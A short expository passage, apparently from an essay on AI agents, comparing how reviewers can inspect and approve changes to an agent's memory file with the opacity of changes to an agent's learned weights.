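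An agent with fixed weights and a growing memory file is also hard to evaluate, because the company tests it with an empty folder or a few sample notes and the customer uses it with a year's worth. But a reviewer can read what changed in the file since the last test, approve the notes that matter and run the agent without the rest. If the agent learns in its weights, the reviewer can see that millions of numbers have changed but must rely on tests and readers to learn what the changes mean.
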